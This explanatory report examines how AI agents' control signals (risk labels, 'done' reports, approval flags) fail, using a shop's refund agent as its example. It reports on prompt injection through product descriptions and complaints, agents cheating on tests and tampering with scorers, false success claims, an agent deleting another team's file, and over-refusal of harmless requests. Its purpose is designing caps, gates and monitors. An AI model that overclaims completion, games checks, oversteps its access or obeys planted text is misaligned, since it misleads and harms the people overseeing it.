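The shop needs both rates because overall accuracy is misleading when risky cases are rare. This model is right in 89.5% of cases, but one that never flagged anything would be right in 95%. The false-negative rate is also harder to estimate. The 10 missed refunds are among 865 that the model did not flag, so if the shop checked 100 of those at random, it would find about one of the missed refunds.

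The labels can be debatable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) measured the same two rates on 125 actions by coding agents, calling them the "missed-danger rate" and "false-alarm rate". The set included disguised attacks and harmless commands that look alarming. One author supplied all the reference labels, so the results measure agreement with that person's judgement. The shop could have two employees label the same refunds separately to see how often they agree, since a model cannot match both when they disagree.

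The Cline and OpenHands documentation gives no error rates for these labels. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports some of the closest published figures, but it tested separate models that check an agent's actions, rather than labels from the agent's own model. The test set contained 2,643 synthetic tool calls, labelled against 28 rules. With one of the models, Jev 1.14, adding examples and counterexamples to the rules cut the false-negative rate from 10.7% to 1.8%. The share of 252 harmless actions that the model interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

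Beno works for a vendor, Agent Approve, and tested synthetic actions, which are likely to be less messy than real ones. Still, the false-negative rate fell for all 23 models that Beno could test both ways, and the false-positive rate fell for 21. Moving a threshold usually improves one rate and worsens the other, but clearer rules can improve both. The shop could add a few borderline refunds to its definition of "high" before it changes anything else.

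For the "done" signal, a false negative is a failed task that the model reports as finished, because the report misses the failure. A false positive is a finished task that the model reports as failed. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models control a simulated robot in 25 tasks and state at the end of each whether they had succeeded. A hidden program checked the result without reporting it to the model.

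| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts reported as successful | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 38 (34%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |
| Failed attempts with no report | 3 of 20 (15%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Successful attempts reported as failed | 1 of 55 (2%) | 0 of 37 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |

Among failed attempts that ended with a report, Claude Opus 5 wrongly reported success in 48% of cases in both Claude Code and the researchers' harness. It seems more honest in Claude Code because more attempts there reached a limit before the model could report anything. An evaluation that leaves out missing signals, or counts them as correct, can therefore rank two systems wrongly.

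Figures from customer service are similar. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations by agents built on eight models, most of which have since been replaced. In the retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 47% of its failures, for instance by saying that a return was under way when none existed. In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. In a separate benchmark, AppWorld, some agents wrote "success" in a status field every time they finished, so their false-negative rate on completed runs was 100%. Software that branched on that field would always take the same branch.

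Advani also asked language models to judge from the transcripts whether the customer-service agents had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, largely because confident closing messages misled them. A second model's opinion of the transcript is therefore a poor substitute for an independent label.

Some published rates instead measure the share of "done" reports that were wrong, which depends heavily on how often tasks fail. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered websites so that, for example, a page displayed "Saved" when the server had stored nothing. Of the runs that six agents declared finished on these sites, 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the agent. Yin and colleagues call this the false-positive rate, although it is a share of "done" reports,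 not of failures. Suppose an agent reports "done" after every success and after 47% of its failures. If 22% of its tasks fail, as in Advani's retail conversations, 12% of its "done" reports are wrong. If only 5% fail, the share drops to 2%, even though the agent still reports "done" after 47% of its failures.

A report can also mislead by omission. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents often did not complete the reviews they were given. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs they claimed to have completed the review, and in another 27.5% they did not mention that it was incomplete. A test for explicit claims alone would miss the second group.

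Some agents make the opposite mistake and don't report their success. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the open model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes of a simulated task, but in 201 of them it never reported this and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only 4 episodes. In the shop, such an agent would pay the refund and then keep working on the case until it reached a limit.

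All these rates depend on checking the right outcome. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong branch, so the changes never reached the request they were meant for. An evaluation that used the test results as its label would have counted the report as correct. The shop should likewise check the payment provider's record to confirm that $38 went back to the customer's card, because an "ok" from the refund tool may only mean that it received the request.

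## How control signals go wrong or are manipulated

Why a model gives false signals can matter more than how often it does. If the shop's risk label misses 1% of risky refunds, the shop may lose the price of one espresso machine a month or of several hundred, depending on why the model misses them.

### Three causes of a false signal

Some false signals are unintentional. For example, a model can mistake a shadow in a customer's dark photo for a crack and label the refund low risk. It can also miss a real crack and send an honest customer's case to staff.

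Outsiders also cause false signals through the text they write. A seller may plant a sentence in a product description to get the model to output "case closed", and a customer may word a complaint so that it looks routine.

A model can also keep habits from training, in which developers reward answers that score well. If a confident "done" scored higher than an admission that the work was incomplete, the model may keep writing "done" after deployment, even though its answers are no longer scored.

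| Cause | Who gains | Signals most exposed | Where the errors fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Nobody in particular | All of them | Scattered, but more common in unfamiliar cases |
| Text from outsiders | Whoever wrote the text | Approvals, risk labels, "case closed" | In the cases that pay the writer |
| Habits learned in training | Nobody in the conversation | "Done", status fields, reports of checks | On the side of apparent success |

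### Random errors and aimed errors

Suppose the shop's label catches 99% of the refunds that need approval. In a normal month customers make 100 such requests for $180 each, so the label misses about one, and the shop may lose $180. Then a group of fraudsters finds a wording that reliably produces the label "low" and uses it in 200 requests for $180 each, and the shop loses $36,000. If the shop tests the label again on its old test cases, the result is still 99%, because none of those cases contains the new wording.

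Finding such a wording may not take long. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.99^k

k = 100    63%
k = 300    95%
```

Real attacks on models have succeeded at similar rates. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in the November 2026 competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, a thousand independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each attempt, and when a refund arrives, they know the wording worked.

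The shop can therefore use an average accuracy figure to estimate its losses from accidental errors. For errors that someone causes deliberately, it needs to know the worst outcome that person could cause and how often they could repeat it.

### One model writes the action and the flag

In the shop's refund tool, the model writes the `risk` field in the same output as the refund request, after reading the same history, so a single cause can corrupt both. This is a structural fault in any flag that relaxes oversight and is produced this way, because a check adds protection only if it tends to work when the thing it checks has gone wrong.

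Suppose 1% of the model's refund requests are wrong, and the label misses 1% of wrong requests when the two kinds of error are unrelated. If one planted sentence causes both the wrong request and the "low" label, the label misses nearly all of them:

```
unrelated causes:   10,000 requests × 0.01 × 0.01 =   1 wrong refund paid
one shared cause:   10,000 requests × 0.01 × 1.00 = 100 wrong refunds paid
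```

The fault can occur without an attacker. If a model mistakes a shadow for a crack, it will treat the refund as owed, and nothing in that reading would lead it to label the request "high". Asking it to explain the label wouldn't help much, because the explanation would rest on the same misreading.

How much harm a corrupted flag does depends on what happens without the flag. If the shop normally pays small refunds automatically and the flag can only send extra cases to staff, a corrupted flag leaves the shop where it would have been with no flag. If staff normally approve every refund and a "low" label lets the model skip them, a corrupted flag removes a check that would have caught the mistake.

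### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

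The shop's agent is a deputy in this sense. Customers and sellers cannot use the payment tool, but the agent can, and it reads what they write. The agent is also harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. A programmer could make the compiler check whether the user who supplied a file name had permission to write to that file. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, and its output does not record which sentence led to which request.

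A cautious designer can instead assume that a decision is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input. For the shop's "refund approved" signal, the designer would list everything the model reads before it produces the signal and ask who could have written each part.

| What the model reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Instructions and refund policy | The shop |
| Price and order date | The shop's software |
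| Delivery date and tracking history | The carrier |
| Delivery note in the order record | The customer, at checkout |
| Product description | The outside seller |
| Complaint and photo | The customer |
| Notes from an earlier conversation | The model, after reading all of the above |

The signal therefore deserves no more trust than a message from the customer or the seller, both of whom have money at stake. The delivery note and the product description are easy to overlook because they come from the shop's own database, even though outsiders wrote them. The model's notes are even more misleading because they look like an internal record, but a sentence from a complaint may have shaped them. The same is true of the summary that replaces the older part of a long conversation.

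The rule covers only inputs that can change the result. When the thirty-day check is written as code, it reads only two dates, so the customer can't influence that part of the decision through anything in the complaint. If the model makes the same calculation as part of a broader judgement, every sentence in the history can affect it.

Taken literally, the rule means that software should trust almost every signal from a support agent only as much as a stranger's message, because the agent's job is to read such messages. The signals can still be useful. Human clerks also act on what customers tell them, but their employers limit what they may do on a customer's word alone.

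### Manipulation of real products

Outsiders can influence these signals in practice. Mindgard reported in *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (2025) that text planted in a project could lead Cline, the coding agent whose model sets its own approval flag, to run unsafe commands without approval. Outside text can also influence which model a router chooses and how much reasoning a model does, which may lead to weaker answers or larger bills.

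Rule-based filters have failed too. NVD's *CVE-2026-30313* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that attackers could bypass the list of permitted commands in a product called DSAI-Cline. Replacing a model's flag with code does not by itself make a check reliable. Still, a programmer can fix a faulty rule and test the fix, whereas nobody can list every wording that might mislead a model.

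### Habits learned in training

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by giving each model 25 scenarios and averaging the share of runs in which it cheats. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the agent or crossing a boundary it should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

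These scenarios test for cheating, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent would cheat in a shop. The differences between models are more informative. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a shop that switches models, even within one company's range, may change how reliable its "done" signal is without changing its code. More capable models aren't necessarily more honest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model in its analysis of cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat, with no clear trend as capability increased.

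Text an agent reads can bring out such a habit. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Nobody retrained the models between these conditions, so the difference came entirely from the text they read.

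Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. A second model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat in the record went on to cheat. The record showed them how to cheat as well as the reviewer's verdict. The effect also carried over to new problems within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had begun with an empty record. Handing over to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes removed most of the effect, lowering the rate to 39%.

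The models differed here as well. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also used only programming tasks in which no honest solution could pass, so the temptation to cheat was stronger than in most refund requests.

### What this means for "done"

In one of Vaid's smaller experiments, some agents worked alone and read an additional sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of these, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The software's condition for accepting work had become a target. A shop's completion signal can become a target in the same way if the shop tells its agent that a case counts as resolved once the `resolution` field has a value. The agent can fill in the field whether or not the customer has the money.

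False reports of this kind mostly overstate success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected when users challenged them, 69% overstated success. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents and compared their final reports with records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

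Software can therefore pass a case to staff whenever its status is "not finished", which is usually true, but should give "done" much less weight, even in simple cases. Advani found that agents falsely reported success more often on easier tasks, where they claimed to have finished after doing very little.

The cause of this tendency is uncertain, but *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* offers two explanations. Graders in training may prefer reports that claim completeness to reports that admit a gap, which would teach models that admitting gaps lowers their score. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and models would make false claims only when the work became tedious. The researchers tested neither explanation, but the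 first has some support from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

### Training models to report honestly

If training taught models to overstate their success, different training might teach them to admit failure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, the software asks it for a confession, a second output in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns another for the admission.

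*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might not learn to cheat on the confession too. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. Training then favours the trick. Confessing honestly is easier, because the model only has to show what it did. Even if a false confession would also fool its grader 50% of the time, an honest one scores better on average as long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

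An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports the argument. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to put false word counts after its sentences, and the grader caught fewer and fewer of the failures. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

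Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess averaged 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all answers, but a shop would need the false-negative rate, which is the share of violations that go unconfessed. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of its answers, for example, that rate would have been 22%.

Most missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake, so confession training addresses learned habits much better than honest errors. Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a later version of the training. The main change was that the model more often named a violation outright where it had previously said it was unsure, which may reflect greater thoroughness rather than greater honesty. Results appeared to get worse on one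 test, where the model could answer badly to avoid a condition that blocked its deployment. It often admitted that its answers were wrong but not why it gave them.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) trained models to admit factual errors and then questioned them about hidden objectives. Their answers could be used to detect those objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Without the training, the model lied and the score was 0. But Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the method also led the model to make more factual mistakes.

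Admissions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on up to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. An agent that confesses too readily would fill the shop's staff queue with cases where nothing had gone wrong.

Results with released models are less encouraging than those from the training experiments. After o3, OpenAI gave models impossible tasks in training and rewarded them for admitting failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested GPT-5.6 models, which came out later, and found that in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, the models either claimed the review was complete or did not disclose the gap. These were ordinary final reports, not separate confessions, so the result does not refute the newer method, but it suggests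 that honesty about impossible tasks may not extend to tasks that are merely long. AISI did ask models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited, but the models did not reliably acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time.

Confessions also have the same structural fault as the approval flag. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in the confessing model having the same weights as the model that acted and being able to draw on all its earlier internal reasoning. This probably does help detect deliberate shortcuts. But if a seller's planted sentence has led the shop's agent to close a complaint, that sentence is still in the history when the software asks for a confession, and the model would have to recognise the text it has just obeyed as an attack.

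## Limits on what a control signal can do

The shop can limit the effects of a false signal even though it cannot ensure that every signal is true. One way is a cap, a limit that software outside the model places on how much, how often or in which direction a signal can change what happens. A daily cap on refunds holds whether the model misread a photo or followed a planted instruction, so the shop can set it without knowing which error will occur.

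### Kinds of cap

The table applies six kinds of cap to the shop's agent. Each leaves a gap, so the shop would normally combine several.

| Cap | In the shop | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | A refund is at most $50 and goes to the card that paid. | Any number of $50 refunds |
| Rate | The software pays at most 20 refunds an hour. | A steady loss for as long as nobody notices |
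| Running total | Automatic refunds add up to at most $500 a day. | Another $500 the next day |
| Time or step budget | A run ends after 15 model calls or ten minutes. | Harm that takes a single step |
| Delay | A refund becomes final four hours after the request. | Any bad refund that nobody cancels in time |
| Direction | The label "high" sends a refund to staff, and "low" changes nothing. | Bad refunds that the model does not flag |

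Suppose that a group of fraudsters finds a wording that gets any refund of up to $50 approved, and that the staff notice after three hours. The possible loss depends on which caps are in place:

```
$50 a refund, one every 10 seconds:    $50 × 360 × 3 = $54,000
$50 a refund, at most 20 an hour:      $50 × 20 × 3  =  $3,000
the same, with a total cap of $500:                       $500
```

The first two losses grow the longer the fraud goes unnoticed. If it ran overnight for 12 hours, the loss with the rate cap would be $12,000, while the total cap would still limit it to $500. A total cap that resets every day allows $15,000 in losses a month if nobody checks, so the software should alert someone whenever the agent reaches the cap.

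Refunds to honest customers also count towards the total. If they come to $300 on a normal day, a $500 cap will rarely delay anyone. During an attack, fraudsters may use up the remaining $200, and later customers will have to wait for an employee. Giving each customer a separate total would not remove the need for the overall cap, because an attacker can open more accounts. The shop also needs a $50 limit on total automatic refunds per order, so that the model cannot get around a refusal by splitting the amount.

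The code has to count each refund before paying it. Suppose the day's total is $460 when two conversations each request a $38 refund. If the software checks both requests against $460 before recording either payment, both pass and the total reaches $536. To prevent this, the code can first add each amount to the total, in a step that no other request can interrupt, and subtract it if the payment fails. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested the same fault with spending on model calls. Agents working in parallel overspent a shared budget in 30 of 30 runs without this protection, and in none with a properly locked counter.

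Khan also collected 63 confirmed incidents, across 21 software frameworks, in which agents exceeded their budgets. A loop that retries a failed step for a few cents each time can run up thousands of dollars in charges before anyone notices. Khan proposes reserving money before each model call. The software estimates the most the call could cost, refuses the call if the budget can't cover that amount, and returns the unused part afterwards. This prevents the overspending that occurs when the price is known only after the response. But the default estimate reserves four to six times the real cost, so an agent may have to stop while it still has money for another call. The estimate can also be too low for models that reason before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length doesn't cover.

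A budget can also account for progress. *Bounded Loops* (2026) combines limits on attempts, tokens and elapsed time with a rule that ends a run after a set number of consecutive attempts change nothing. If the shop's agent kept calling a broken tracking service, this rule would end the run long before the agent used up its 15 calls.

The permitted range can cover a payment's destination as well as its amount. If the payment tool can only return money to the original card, it needs no argument for the destination, and planted text cannot change where the money goes. Samani and Atkeson call the set of options open to a model its latitude, and point out that a system can restrict it only if something other than the model enforces the restriction.

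Delaying refunds lets the shop cancel any that are not yet final. If refunds become final after two hours and the staff notice the fraud after three, the shop loses only the refunds from the first hour, which total $50 × 20 = $1,000. With a four-hour delay, it loses nothing. Card refunds often take days to arrive anyway, so a few extra hours would hardly matter to an honest customer.

### The rule of direction

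Under the rule of direction, a model's signal may add oversight but may not remove it without confirmation from outside the model. In code, the rule takes the form of a missing line:

```
needs_staff = amount > 50 or paid_today + amount > 500
if risk == "high": needs_staff = True      # nothing sets it back to False
```

A planted sentence can still make the model write "low" on a $180 refund, but the refund waits for an employee regardless.

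A signal that at first only adds oversight can gradually replace it. The shop might start with an automatic refund limit of $50, add a risk label as an extra check, and later raise the limit to $200 because the label seems to work. A "low" label then replaces an employee's approval for refunds between $50 and $200. The shop can test for this by asking whether it would keep the $200 limit if it deleted the label.

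A "done" signal also removes oversight, because staff stop looking at closed cases. For a refund, the payment provider's record can serve as the outside confirmation, since the model cannot write it.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) builds this principle into a program that checks an agent's tool calls. The program takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so a claim by the model that the user has approved a change has no effect. A user's confirmation also covers only one change, so the agent has to ask again before the next. The shop would need to be stricter, because a customer can confirm a new address but should not be able to confirm that the shop owes a refund. The code should also read only specific fields from tool results, such as the price and the delivery date, because outsiders write some of the text in those results.

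Signals that add oversight can still do harm if there are too many of them. If a seller's planted text makes the agent mark every complaint "high", the staff queue fills up and urgent cases wait. A cap on the rate of handovers would help if the extra cases wait and the software alerts a manager. If the software refunded the extra cases automatically, an attacker could flood the queue to get refunds without review.

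### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of software that limits each automatic action but not the sum of those actions. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Too high an angle can make the wing lose lift. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

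Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee described the design of Boeing's MCAS software in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash. During development, Boeing raised the limit on stabilizer movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software did not limit the total movement, so two activations that nobody reversed would move the stabilizer 5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but this also reset MCAS, which could activate again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

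*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the changes. The revised software compares both sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ too much. It allows one activation each time the angle becomes too high. It also limits each command based on the resulting stabilizer position, so that the pilots can always control pitch with the control column alone. The original software did not account for that position.

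The last of these changes caps the accumulated effect at what a person can still correct. The shop could likewise base its daily refund limit on the loss it could absorb, however each refund looks by itself. The case also shows a weakness in the rule of direction. MCAS existed to protect the aircraft, so its designers could easily have classed every activation as a move in the safe direction. Protective commands therefore need limits on their size and number too.

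### Using a prediction without trusting it

Some signals are useful as advice even if they are sometimes wrong. Suppose each step the model takes costs $1, and handing the case to an employee costs $10, however much work is left. At the start, the model predicts how many steps it will need. If this prediction were always right, the software could minimize the total cost by immediately handing over any case that needed more than ten steps and letting the model finish the others.

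If the software always follows the model's prediction, the cost has no limit, because the model may predict six steps for a case that never ends. Ignoring the prediction is safe but wasteful. The software can let the model take nine steps and hand over at the start of the tenth, which costs at most 9 + 10 = 19 when the best possible cost is 10, and never more than twice the best possible cost.

Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a paper first published in 2018, found a rule between these two. They studied a skier who can rent skis by the day or buy them without knowing how long the skiing will last, which is the same problem. Their rule has a parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

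```
if the model predicts 10 steps or more:  hand over at the start of step 10 × λ
otherwise:                               hand over at the start of step 10 / λ
(rounding up)

cost ÷ best possible cost  ≤  1 + λ       if the prediction is right
                           ≤  1 + 1/λ     whatever the prediction is
```

With λ = 0.5, the software hands over at step 5 if the model predicts ten steps or more, and at step 20 otherwise. Its cost is at most 1.5 times the minimum possible when the prediction is right and at most 3 times when it is wrong. For each type of prediction, the table shows a correct case and the worst case.

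| Predicted steps | Steps needed | Cost under the rule | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 5 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 20 or more | 19 + 10 = 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

Small errors do less damage than large ones. Kumar and colleagues prove a second bound that rises with the size of the error. For example, if the model predicts 11 steps and the case needs 10, the ratio is at most 1.7.

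The parameter λ sets how much the software relies on the prediction. A smaller λ means more reliance, which gives better results when the prediction is correct but allows worse ones when it is wrong.

| λ | Hand over at step, if 10 or more predicted | Hand over at step, if fewer predicted | Limit when right | Limit when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 50 | 1.2 | 6 |
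| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

At λ = 1 the prediction has no effect. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the limit for correct predictions by only 0.3 but doubles the limit for wrong ones, so a shop whose customers might influence the prediction has little reason to set λ that low.

The limit of 3 holds even if an attacker wrote the prediction, because the proof assumes nothing about the prediction's source. The proof does assume that every step costs the same and that a handover always costs 10, but a handover costs more if the staff queue is full. If one of the steps can issue a refund, the rule limits the cost of the agent's work but not the amount refunded, which needs its own cap.

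### Enforcement outside the model

A cap is only as reliable as the software that applies it. Engineers who build aircraft and robots have long had to use components they can't fully verify, and some of their methods also apply to the shop.

A shield is a small program that intercepts each action and checks it against a formal rule. *SiLR* (2026) describes a 2018 method by Alshiekh and colleagues that generates the shield automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. For the shop, such a statement might be "no refund until the carrier has scanned the returned parcel". The resulting program has two states, before and after the scan, and blocks refunds in the first. Some shields replace a forbidden action with a permitted one, which would be risky in the shop because the agent might already have promised the customer the original amount.

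Samani and Atkeson caution that such a filter blocks only violations that its own model of the system can predict. A shield with access to the price and the scan date can block a refund larger than the price, but it cannot determine whether the kettle was cracked.

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, adds a safe fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts as a high-performance controller that learns, a monitor, a simpler verified controller, and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers. When the system nears the edge of its safe range, the simpler controller takes over. In the shop, the language model would be the high-performance controller. The fallback could be a short program that acknowledges the complaint, records the order number and puts the case in the staff queue.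 Its worst failure would be a slow reply, because it can't make payments.

The switch has to happen early enough for the fallback to keep the system safe. A program that takes over after a payment cannot take the money back. If up to three $50 refunds may be in progress at once, the software must switch when completed refunds reach $350 to guarantee that the total stays within $500. The fallback should also fail for different reasons than the main controller. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants the main concern is a software fault that affects every identical copy at once. A second copy of the shop's language model would be a poor fallback for the same reason.

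The guarantees from aviation do not carry over automatically. *ADMITBench* (2026), which applies the same separation to industrial advice from language models, states that its checks do not inherit the formal safety guarantees of a verified system. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) attributes part of the difference to the kinds of mistakes involved. Shields usually keep a controller within limits that engineers can state formally, whereas an agent that changes cloud software can make mistakes of meaning, and judgements about those remain probabilistic. The shop, for example, can guarantee that automatic refunds stay below $500 a day but has no formula for deciding whether a customer deserves a refund.

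A policy engine applies a set of rules to every tool call. In the NOMOS system, a language model translates a written policy into rules once, in advance, and ordinary code then checks each call against them in microseconds. The translation can introduce serious errors. Yu and colleagues found that the model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating users, which would have stopped every conversation. In one test on a retailer's policy, three of the five rules would not have worked without automatic checks for such defects.

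The form of a rule also determines what happens when information is missing. If the carrier's record is empty, a rule that forbids refunds for parcels the carrier has marked "delivered intact" allows the refund, while a rule that requires a damage report blocks it. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for authorisation because a missing fact then leads to a refusal.

CaMeL, another system for controlling tool calls, also restricts what can influence the agent's plan. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and another reads outside text but cannot call tools. An interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and applies the security policy before every tool call. In the shop, this would keep a seller's product description from changing the plan. It would protect less against a dishonest customer, because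 the plan is based on the customer's own message.

### Written rules and enforced gates

A shop could also write its limits into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested this with a frontier model. In episodes meant to provoke violations, the agent still made forbidden calls 13% to 15% of the time. It also refused about 9% of harmless requests, so relying on instructions alone can make an agent less useful as well as less safe.

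*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) reports an experiment designed to compare written rules directly with an enforced gate. Coding agents often read a file of rules stored with a project. Dhuri wrote a one-page version and gave three agents tasks with a tempting forbidden step, such as an old route to a service marked "do not use", a destructive administrator command, or a planted instruction to send away an access token. The gate was a filter between the agent and a mock service that checked each request against a fixed list, without using a model. Dhuri turned off the agents' own permission prompts.

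| Condition | Forbidden requests |
|---|---|
| Gate, no rules file | Agents tried in 3 of 45 runs, and the gate blocked them all. |
| Gate and rules file | Agents tried in 2 of 45 runs, and the gate blocked them all. |
| No gate, a neutral file without rules | Requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. |
| No gate, rules file | Not run |

These tests do not show whether written rules work alone, because an error in Dhuri's script meant that the agents never had the rules file without the gate. A fourth test, in which a file recommended an invented software package, had no gate, and no agent added the package in the 30 runs with the rules file or with no file. The experiment therefore shows that the gate stopped the requests it was built to stop, but not how many the rules would have prevented.

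Agents without a gate also rarely broke the rules. In three of the seven runs, the service itself refused the request. By Dhuri's stricter, preregistered measure, agents without a gate broke the rules in 4 of 60 runs, counting the package test. Most of the forbidden requests came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, while Claude Code made none. A shop that tried its agent on a few dozen cases might well see no violations and conclude that it needed no gate, but even a 1% rate would matter over thousands of conversations a month.

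The rules file unexpectedly lowered one agent's scores on ordinary programming tasks. One line in the file told agents to make certain operations check a special key, so that repeating them would do no harm. OpenAI's Codex applied this rule more widely than the tasks required, and the share of hidden tests it passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. A gate avoids such differences in interpretation, but Dhuri's gate worked only because all the forbidden requests could be listed in advance.

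### The loss of usefulness

Enforced policies also block some legitimate work. Yu and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent completed with and without a gate when the agent was not under attack. They also tested Progent, a system in which a model writes permissions for each task.

| System and tasks | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, online retailer | 52.4% | 50.2% |
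| NOMOS, travel booking | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| NOMOS, banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| NOMOS, email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| NOMOS, Slack messages | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Progent, banking | 79.2% | 62.5% |

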